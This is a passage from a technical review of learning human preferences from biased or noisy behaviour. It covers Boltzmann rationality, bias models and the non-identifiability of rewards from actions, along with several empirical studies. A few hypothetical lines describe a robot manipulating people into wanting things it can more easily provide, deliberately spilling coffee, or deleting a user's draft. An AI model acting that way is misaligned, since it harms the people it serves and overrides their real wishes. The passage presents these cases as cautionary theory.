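The researchers then tried the method with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. They deliberately made demonstrating difficult: participants had to steer at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing. Participants could take as long as they liked over comparisons. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

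Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. If the tests treated all 35 trials as independent, the p-values are too small, because each person contributed five of them. The study measured β under ideal conditions, since both phases used the same interface and similar tasks.

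Outside a laboratory, it may be hard to get someone to pursue a reward function that isn't their own. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead estimate the rationality parameter β from ordinary feedback by averaging over the possible reward functions. This would work only if something fixes the scale of the reward, since otherwise the learner can infer only the product of β and the reward.

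### A low β as an alarm

If a person's behaviour looks almost random under every candidate reward function, a robot can treat this as a sign that it lacks a feature. Bobu and colleagues' 2020 method computes a joint posterior over the weights and β, and fixes the overall size of the weights so that values of β are comparable across reward functions. When all the probability is at β = 0, the robot keeps its prior and in effect ignores the person.

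In one example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot has features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table gave the right weights and the highest available β. A real person's noisier demonstration gave the same weights with a somewhat lower β. The third demonstration was also perfect, but its aim was to keep the cup away from the person's body, and the robot had no feature for that. The posterior then spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β. The robot could then ask for clarification or discard the input.

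This calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond to a push while moving. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had already presented a faster version for that purpose. In its example, a woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The push also brings the arm closer to the table, so a robot that can take into account its distance from the table but not from a person's body will learn to stay low.

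To avoid this, the robot first works out how the push, u, changed the features it knows about. It then finds the gentlest push, u\*, that would have changed them in the same way, and estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, such as seven for an arm with seven joints. If the squared size of the push is 10 and that of the gentlest equivalent is 9, the estimate is 3.5. If the gentlest equivalent is only 2, the estimate drops to 0.44. Someone who wanted the arm closer to the table would have pushed it straight down, so a hard sideways push was probably meant for something else.

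The robot converts this estimate into a probability that the push was relevant, meaning that the person intended to correct a feature the robot knows about. To do so, it compares the estimate with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then updates its weights by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\, \rho\, \left[\Phi(\text{corrected path}) - \Phi(\text{original path})\right]$$

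The weights θ are penalties here, Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the update. The factor ρ is the probability that the push was relevant, given the estimated β and the change in the features. The rule reduces to the ordinary update when ρ = 1, and the robot learns nothing when ρ = 0.

### Tests with people

Bobu and colleagues first recorded 12 people pushing a robot arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup it carried. The researchers then analysed the same pushes with different features removed, so that a push could be relevant in one analysis and irrelevant in another. The estimated β was close to zero for irrelevant pushes and significantly higher for relevant ones (p = 0.0017). It varied widely among relevant pushes because some people corrected the robot more efficiently than others.

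In the main study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the necessary feature in one task and lacked it in another. Each participant used both the new method and one that learned fully from every push. When the feature was missing, the new method led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the new method's added caution made no significant difference to regret (p = 0.9991). Participants rated the new method better at avoiding unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but not at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

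Those ratings are unsurprising, since the alarm stops the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it the right one. A person who wants the arm further from their body must keep pushing it away until someone adds a feature for that distance.

### Noise, a missing feature or a wrong choice set?

A low β has several possible causes. One user has a tremor, another wants the cup kept away from their body, and a third has a joystick that can't produce the movement they want. Input from all three may look nearly random, but the robot should average over more input from the first user, acquire a new feature for the second, and correct its choice set for the third. If it treats every low β as a sign of a missing feature, it will ignore valid corrections from the user with the tremor, who may depend on the robot most.

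The robot can also fail to detect that its model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that a robot may explain behaviour fairly well with the features it has and mistake a missing feature for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot considers more reward functions, because one of them will usually fit a single demonstration. They expect the problem to become apparent only when the robot has more, and more varied, input that no single reward function can explain. Even such input may not reveal a wrong choice set, as the repeated spills in the coffee example showed.

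Calibration could help identify ordinary noise. If a user has a β of 5 on a known task and 0.4 on a new one, general clumsiness is an unlikely explanation. The robot may lack a feature, or the new task may require movements that this user can't make. Repeated corrections would also help, because a tremor pushes the arm in scattered directions, while someone who wants more space pushes it the same way every time. But a user may also push the same way every time because their controls work in only one direction, or because they always misjudge the tilt of the cup in the same way.

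## What if the person's mistakes follow a pattern?

A user who always misjudges the tilt of a cup in the same way has a bias, and no value of β describes it. More data averages out random errors but can make a bias look like a preference. If the designer knows the bias, they can include it in the human model, and the learner can then infer what the user was aiming for.

### Temptation and false beliefs

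Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled two common departures from rational choice. They mention people who smoke every day and wish they could quit. A model might predict very well when such a person will smoke and still be wrong about what the person wants.

One systematic mistake is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If a step is a day and k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to the person now, so they prefer $100 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 to them now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the larger reward, then abandons the plan when the smaller, earlier one comes close.

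What they do about it depends on whether they see it coming. In the model, the value of action a at delay d is

$$\mathrm{EU}_d(s, a) = \frac{1}{1 + kd}\, r(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s', a')\right]$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. A naive person predicts a′ as if their future self will discount from today's standpoint, at delay d + 1. A sophisticated person knows that their future self will start again from delay 0. Both then choose by the Boltzmann rule.

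In Evans and colleagues' example, a hungry person can reach a vegetarian café by a short route that passes a donut shop or by a longer route that avoids it. Another branch of the donut shop is slightly closer to the start. To put numbers on it, let a donut be worth 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, and let the café be worth 10 one step after arrival. The nearer donut shop is 5 steps away and the other one 6. The café is 8 steps away by the short route and 10 by the long one. With k = 1, the plans have these values:

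| Plan | Value at the start | Value one step before the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 0.81 | – |
| Second donut shop | 0.68 | 3.00 |
| Café by the short route | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Café by the long route | 0.83 | – |

The naive person sets off for the café by the short route and ends up eating donuts. The sophisticated person realises that the short route leads to the donut shop and is therefore worth only 0.68, so they take the long route.

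A learner without this bias in its human model can explain the naive person's path only as noise, because someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer shop and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. Evans and colleagues' learner can also infer that the person is naive and likes the café better, but not by enough to resist the donuts. With the numbers above, this requires the café to be worth between about 8 and 15.

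The learner also received three choices by one person, who went for donuts twice and took the long route to the café once. It inferred a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is also consistent with an even split. The comparison tests only whether the model agrees with human judges, because the person was fictional and had no true preference to recover.

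A false belief could also explain the long route. If the route passes a noodle shop that has closed, the person may have wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, and settled for the café after finding it closed. The learner allows for this by representing the person's beliefs as a probability distribution over possible states of the world, which may be wrong, and assuming the person chooses what looks best on average under those beliefs. The more explanations the learner allows, the less it can conclude from a single walk. When people did not know what the walker believed, they explained the walks by false beliefs or simple preferences more often than by temptation.

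### Where each bias enters the calculation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, cover more biases by altering the standard calculation of a rational plan, the Bellman update:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\left[\,r(s, a, s') + \gamma V_i(s')\,\right]$$

V(s) is the total reward a person can expect from state s onwards. For each action, the update averages over the states that might come next, adding the immediate reward to the value of the next state, and then it takes the best action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Repeating the update until the values settle gives the rational plan. Each bias changes one part:

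| Part of the update | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | A weighted average, with weights proportional to exp(β × value) | Boltzmann noise |
| P | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control if n is above 1, since likely outcomes look certain |
| P | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescale | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if negative |
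| r | log(1 + gain) for gains, −c log(1 + loss) for losses | Risk attitudes, including loss aversion if c is large |
| r + γV | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | Caring about the most intense moment, not the total |
| r + γV | (r + V)/(1 + kV) | Hyperbolic discounting |
| γ | A lower value | Myopia |
| Number of updates | Stop after h | Myopia with a fixed horizon |

The researchers simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments and gave the learner the correct human model. They scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that its posterior gave to the true reward function. With 30 observed actions, every type of bias except the risk attitudes had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality, and optimism did best. Many other settings made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that biases are usually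 informative.

In a grid with a hole and two rewards, a myopic person's path can reveal more about the rewards than a rational person's. The larger reward is worth 4, and the smaller one, which is closer, is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person walks round the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so a learner can't work out the smaller reward's value from their path. A myopic person who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so a learner that knows about the myopia can infer its value.

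The same thing happened in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge and the learner considered four reward functions. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same merge, and the learner gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned three steps ahead, a reward function that strongly favored speed led it to leave the road to overtake, and the probability given to the true reward function rose to about 50%.

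Ordinary noise can also help the learner. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 1 or 2 units. A rational person always picks A in both cases. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 unit and 88% of the time if it is 2, so enough choices reveal the size of the difference, but only if the learner knows β.

### The cost of assuming noise

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume that people with other biases were Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10. This wrong assumption made its inferences far worse than the biases had when the learner knew about them. The learner would often have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

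In the grid, a person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the larger reward and walks to the smaller one. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the smaller reward were worth nearly as much as the larger, so that is what the learner infers.

In many cases, a learner with an inexact model of the person's bias still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true when the learner assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and when it represented myopia by a low γ but the person actually had a fixed horizon, or the reverse.

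The comparison puts the Boltzmann model at some disadvantage, because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes and a β of 10 makes the learner confident. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β recovered much of the lost reward for some biases, though not for optimism.

### Mistakes that repeat

A designer may know that people are consistent without knowing which bias they have. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but for four days the person takes route A. A Boltzmann model with a known reward function still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

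Their alternative puts the noise on the whole policy instead of on each choice. With J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average,

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

The person in effect draws a policy once and keeps it, so a mistake in one state tends to recur whenever the person returns to that state. The learner updates its beliefs about which policy the person drew after each action it sees.

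Suppose there are two routes, A and B, B is better by 2.5 units, and β = 1. The ordinary model predicts route A with a probability of 8% every day. Suppose instead that the person has one of two habits, taking A on 90% of days or taking B on 90% of days. The B habit earns 2 units more per day on average, so the A habit starts with a probability of 12%. The predicted chance of A is then 20% on the first day, 54% after one trip by A, and 90% after four such trips.

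Real policies cover a vast number of states, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a random vector. Each value of the vector produces a different policy. Training favors policies that get high reward and differ from one another. A second network then learns to predict a person's next action from their actions so far.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their new model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate recorded players, although the only human data it used came from the game it was predicting, which lasted about three minutes. The Boltzmann model did badly partly because players often stood still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left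 those moments out, it improved but still did worse than the other two models.

The players' goal was known, and the researchers left reward inference to future work. The commuter example suggests how that inference might change. Suppose the learner initially considers the person equally likely to prefer either route. Under the ordinary model, four trips by A raise the probability that the person prefers A from 50% to 99.995%. Under the habit model, the probability rises to only 88%, and more trips would leave it there because they all reflect one choice of habit. The learner in the spilled coffee example grew more certain of the wrong answer with every identical demonstration. A model of this kind would limit that certainty, but it would also learn slowly from people whose mistakes really are independent.

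### Wrong about how the world works

People can also make systematic mistakes because they misunderstand the controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that people act nearly optimally for the world as they imagine it. Their Bellman update therefore replaces the true transition probabilities P with the person's own beliefs about what each action does.

Their method estimates these beliefs from tasks whose reward function is known, then uses them to infer rewards in new tasks. One known task is not enough, because if the person is heading for a target, a belief that every button leads straight to it explains whatever they press. Several tasks with different targets rule out that belief, because one set of beliefs has to explain the person's choices in all of them.

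In a simulated grid, users were wrong about what their buttons did, so a button they thought moved them left might move them down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from their paths. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards once it used estimates of what the users believed each button did.

Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did best explained their play. Reddy and colleagues used this inferred belief to work out where a player expected each button press to take the craft, and their program fired whichever thrusters would take it there. Players landed significantly more often with this help, and their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75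 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly might play much the same way. The study also didn't test whether the estimates improve reward inference for real people.

### Acting or teaching?

People may also depart from the best action on purpose because they know the learner is watching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a literal person, who acts without trying to teach, from a pedagogic one, who chooses actions that teach the learner.

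Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses each surface half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Now the robot sees someone use the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal lowers its probability that grass is allowed from a half to a third, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero. If the person was actually literal, the second robot has ruled out something that may well be true. The opposite mistake, treating a pedagogic person as literal, only leaves the robot less sure than it could have been.

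Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering holds in general when the person and the robot share the same payoff U. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ for the robots that assume each. Then

$$U(H_1, R_1) \;\geq\; U(H_1, R_0) \;\geq\; U(H_0, R_0) \;\geq\; U(H_0, R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher, and the last because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. The middle one depends on the assumption that teaching helps a robot that takes people literally. So a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that fails to recognise a teacher. The proof doesn't show how large the difference is.

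The test used data from 60 people who had crossed grids with three colours of tile, each of which was either safe or lost them points. In half the experiment, people were simply asked to score points. In the other half, they were told that someone else would learn from their path. As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with people who were only trying to score points than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

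The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. In simulations, this mix of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points and hardly affected the literal robot. That drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways nobody had identified.

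### People who are still learning

All the models so far assume that the person has a fixed way of acting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops this assumption. One of its examples is a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The early choices are partly experiments, so a recommender that treats them as settled tastes will infer the wrong preferences.

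The paper first assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward they lose per choice shrinks towards zero. The simple rule of assuming that the person's latest action is the best one then works well. Following this rule loses, in total, at most one more unit of reward than the person's own mistakes do.

But the learner may not be able to find out more than that. Suppose someone picks the same film genre every time. They may like it best, or they may like all genres equally, and the learner can't tell which, however much data it has. This is the counterpart of Chan and colleagues' finding, since a person who no longer makes mistakes doesn't reveal how much worse the alternatives are.

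The learner can estimate rewards relative to their average if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on reward estimates that converge to the truth. To do this, it takes the logarithm of how often the person picks each option, divides by β and subtracts the average across options. If the person's total estimation error over T choices grows no faster than √T, the learner's total error also grows at roughly that rate, so its average error shrinks towards zero. The bound is weak if the person rarely picks some options. It also requires a known β and excludes anyone with a lasting bias, because their estimates never converge to the truth.

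### Planning further ahead in some places

Myopia can also vary from moment to moment. Someone crossing a road may plan only a step or two ahead when a car is close and much further when the road is clear. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) train several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, with a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network sets each policy's weight in each state.

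They applied this to 52 people in a simulated pedestrian crossing and 47 in a highway overtaking game. The table gives the share of actions in new episodes that each model's top prediction got right:

| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
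| Depth varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the crossing task, a single fixed depth produced most of the gain over the standard method. On the highway, about half of the gain came from letting the depth vary with the state. Direct imitation still predicted best, as expected, since it is trained only to predict.

The new method inferred much the same rewards as the standard method, even though it modeled how people plan considerably better. The two methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, and two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly better or about equally well. Either the standard method's rewards were reasonable to begin with or both methods share an error. The study can't show which because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

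### One more assumption to get wrong

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) call for human models that also vary with the person, the context and time, though they acknowledge that this will probably make learning harder. A sceptic could add that each bias included in a model is another assumption that may be false, and that a plain Boltzmann model at least makes few assumptions.

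The Boltzmann model makes few assumptions, but one of them, that errors have no pattern, is a strong claim about people. Chan and colleagues' simulations show how badly a learner can do when that claim is false. They also show that modelling a bias roughly correctly works better than modelling none, which suggests that designers needn't wait for a perfect model. But the simulated people had only the bias under study. Milli and Dragan studied real people, and a teaching model made inference worse even with parameters chosen to match those people's behaviour.

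A richer model can predict a person's actions better but infer their goals worse, as Milli and Dragan prove. In their example, one model matches the observed frequencies exactly, yet an inaccurate model identifies the goals better. The learner's prior treats two goals as equally common when one is twice as common in the data, and the inaccurate model happens to compensate for this error. With the right prior, the accurate model would do better. Errors can cancel in other ways too, so correcting one may expose another.

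Most of the evidence from real people concerns prediction or assistance. Of the studies of bias models described here, only Milli and Dragan's compared rewards inferred from real people's behaviour with rewards the experimenters had set, and the simpler model's inferences were more accurate. Designers could check any bias they want to add in the same way, by giving people a known goal and testing whether the model recovers it.

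A learner can also consider several models instead of just one. If the robot on the pavement assigns equal probability to the person teaching and just walking, its probability that grass is allowed falls to 20% instead of zero, and a single step onto the grass can still reverse its conclusion. But someone has to choose which biases the learner considers, unless it can find them in the data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn them from data, with limited success.

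## Can a machine learn a person's biases and goals at the same time?

In the bias models described so far, a designer chose which bias the learner should look for. A learner that had to find the bias itself would have to infer both what the person wants and how they go about getting it from the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that actions alone can't separate the two, however many the learner sees.

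### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a planner p turns a person's wants into actions. It takes a reward function R and returns a policy, π = p(R), so all of the person's skill, clumsiness and bias belongs to p. Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's job as easy as they can by giving it the complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every state. The learner only has to split π into p and R.

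Every reward function R fits the person's policy π when paired with a planner p that returns π whatever its input. Then p(R) = π, and the pair predicts the person's behavior perfectly.

Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple. For the joystick user who spills 75% of the coffee, they are:

- A perfect planner. The reward is 1 for each movement the user makes and 0 for any other, and the user picks the best movement every time.
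- A reversed planner. The reward is −1 for each movement the user makes and 0 for any other, and the user picks the worst movement every time.
- A fixed habit. The reward is zero everywhere, and the user makes these movements regardless.

Sensible explanations also have a twin that predicts the same behaviour. Suppose the user wants the cup upright but is clumsy. The twin reverses the reward, so that it favours spilling, and pairs it with a planner that reverses any reward before acting with the same clumsiness. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations predict the same actions in every task. A robot that accepted the twin would tip out the coffee on purpose, and no demonstration could correct it.

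The robot also can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. In the coffee example, the largest possible loss is 1. A robot that spills half the cup loses 0.5 whether the user wants the cup upright or the coffee spilled, and a robot that spills any other amount loses more than 0.5 in one of the two cases.

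Christiano, who writes on AI safety, uses the name "easy goal inference problem" for the version in which the robot is given a person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. He considers even this version wide open. Elsewhere in machine learning a more accurate model is usually better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a robot imitate that person. To do better than the person, the robot has to identify which of the person's actions were mistakes.

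How a learner separates biases from goals also affects what it counts as manipulation. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, a learner that assumes people plan perfectly concludes that they wanted the product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that gives even a small probability to such explanations may expect to gain by making people want things that are easier to provide.

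### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Scientists also have infinitely many hypotheses that fit their data, and they prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same preference would help a machine tell a person's biases from their goals. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object.

Running p on R produces the policy π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. The three pairs above are barely more complex than π, because a programmer who already has π can write "return π" or "reward whatever π does" in a line or two.

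In the proof, c is the largest number of bits that these short constructions can add to a program in the chosen language. The pairs with the perfect planner, the reversed planner and the fixed habit are therefore each at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. Reversing the planner and negating the reward in any pair also changes its complexity by at most c bits.

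The result therefore matters only for a language in which c is small. This seems to be true of ordinary programming languages, but someone could invent a language in which the program "0" prints the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of bits. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude such a language.

Two pairs within c bits of each other can still differ greatly in probability. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so if reversing the sensible pair takes ten more bits, that pair could start out 1,024 times as probable as the reversed one. That might be enough in practice. But the odds would depend on how the language happens to express a reversal, and observing more behaviour would not change them.

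Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that the intended explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner has to record the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When researchers argued with participants about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, some changed their minds about which answer was rational. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

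These arguments show that the intended explanation is long, but not that a shorter one would produce the same behaviour. The effect of the digits is part of the behaviour, so every fitting pair has to reproduce it. If a brain contains something like a goal and a planning process, the shortest program for its behaviour might contain them too. Similar reasoning could also cast doubt on physics, since a "law of nature" that merely lists everything that ever happens fits all the evidence. Physicists don't consider this a serious problem.

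*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes the same predictions. Either theory will do, because people use them only to predict. But two accounts of a person's biases and goals can make the same predictions forever and still call for opposite kinds of help. It is also far from certain that a brain divides neatly into a goal and a planner. Christiano thinks cognitive scientists are more likely to conclude that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it.

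Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the fixed habit as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures, such as a person who acts from habit in half of all situations and plans perfectly in the rest.

### Learning the planner from many tasks

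In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and three co-authors tried to find out how little a learner has to assume. They describe a student who starts writing a month before a deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that explains this by hyperbolic discounting, rather than by the student's underestimate, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A robot could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

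The researchers represented the planner with a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed throughout that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out a planner that minimizes the negated reward function, which would produce the same behavior, so they added one of two further assumptions.

In one version, the learner was given the reward functions for some of the tasks. It trained the network on 7,000 of these tasks and then froze it. To infer the rewards for 1,000 new tasks, it adjusted its estimates until the network's output matched the person's behaviour. In the other version, the learner was given no reward functions but assumed the person was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner in simulated tasks, then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together to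 fit 8,000 observed policies.

The tasks were grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. The simulated people were a rational one, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a myopic planner, one who overestimated the probability of a move's most likely outcome, and one who underestimated it. Each came with and without Boltzmann noise, making 12 in all. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards. The last column shows how well each method predicted the rational person's actions after the grid's walls moved.

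| Method | Reward, average of 12 people | Reward, rational person | Actions predicted, rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes a rational person | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner started near optimal, then learned with the rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
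| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation that assumes a rational person | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The learner that started from scratch predicted actions best, even in altered grids, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact calculation inferred nearly perfect rewards but predicted only a quarter of the rational person's actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. As in Milli and Dragan's example, the model that predicts actions best may not be the one that infers the right goals.

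Learning the planner raised scores by 7 to 10 points over assuming Boltzmann rationality. The gains were largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the planner learned from known rewards scored about 98%, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption. But using a network instead of an exact calculation lowered the score for the rational person by about 11 points. When people had a bias but no random noise, the exact calculation did better than the planner learned from known rewards for all five biases, even though the calculation assumed no bias.

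The researchers suggest that someone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd the route. If so, a learner could do well on these grids without understanding the person's biases. The exact calculation fell to 8.7% when the person was rational apart from Boltzmann noise, so it doesn't work in general, but an exact planner that accounted for noise might have done better than either.

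In an interview with Filan, Shah said he couldn't formally define planning "the same way". A planner that does one thing when a ball is on a vase and something unrelated otherwise is still a single function. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which excludes such planners, so a preference for simplicity helps once another assumption has excluded the upside-down twin. Filan also pointed out that the strength of the near-optimal assumption depends on how long the training runs, since the network only starts near optimal. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from optimal might be better.

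### Which information breaks the tie?

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions a learner needs "normative", because they concern what counts as a reasonable attempt to get what one wants, and observation can't supply them. The candidates differ in which degenerate explanations they exclude:

| Added information | Perfect planner | Reversed planner | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rewards for some tasks | Excluded if the person errs in them | Excluded | Excluded if behaviour changes with the reward |
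| Person close to optimal | Remains | Excluded | Excluded |
| Many people with one shared planner | Remains | Remains | Excluded if people act differently in the same situation |
| Varied environments | Excluded if wants concern outcomes and stay fixed | Remains | Remains |
| Stated preferences, taken as sincere | Excluded if the person admits a mistake | Excluded | Excluded |
| A psychological model of planning | Remains unless the model also limits the rewards | Excluded | Excluded |

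Known rewards rule out the most explanations of a person's behaviour, but they are hard to obtain. Filan mentions an experimental design in which researchers pay people in lottery tickets. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers a ticket to nothing should value two tickets exactly twice as much as one. The learner then has to assume that people plan for lottery tickets as they plan for their own goals, but Shah and his co-authors expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task.

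The assumption that people are close to optimal still allows for the possibility that they wanted to do exactly what they did. The grid study ruled this out by letting rewards depend on the square but not on the action, so the learner couldn't assign a reward to each move the person made.

Observing a person in varied environments can reveal that they plan badly. A naive diner, who doesn't foresee temptation, sets out for a vegetarian café and gets there unless the route passes a donut shop, in which case they give in and eat donuts. If the diner planned perfectly and cared only about where they ate, no fixed ranking of the two places would explain both outcomes. However, a model that reverses both the diner's preferences and the way they plan explains both outcomes as well as the true model does.

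Predicting what a person will do in a new environment can also depend on knowing what they believe. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent whose aim the observer knows and which always chooses what it believes is best. In their example, a medical program has correctly learned that treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The patients then start taking a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Under one set of causal beliefs that fits everything so far, treatment 1 would now work for 80% and treatment 0 for 20%. Under another that fits equally well, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer can't tell from the program's past choices which treatment it would now pick. A learner has the same problem with people, because their beliefs are part of their planner, and it usually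 doesn't know their aims either.

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem by itself, because their answers are behaviour too, and Christiano's complete policy already includes them. Someone with a reversed planner would say the opposite of what they wanted. Statements help because the learner assumes that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is modest and probably unavoidable, but it has limits, since the order of questions can change what people say about their own values.

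Psychology can rule out planners that human brains are unlikely to use, and a learner could in principle inspect the planner directly. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. Either motive would lead to the same call through a different calculation. To tell which calculation she used, a learner must know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob, which is much harder in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

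Recent work relies heavily on psychological assumptions. Banerjee and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by taking the drivers' reward function as given. Kim and colleagues infer both the reward and the planner from people's play in simulated crossing and overtaking tasks, but all their candidate planners try to maximise the reward, which excludes the reversed planner and the fixed habit. Measures of the inferred planning depth correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity. This provides a check on the inferred planner that doesn't depend on predicting actions, but the inferred rewards still lack such a check. The correlations also need repeating with new people because the participants completed many tests and questionnaires.

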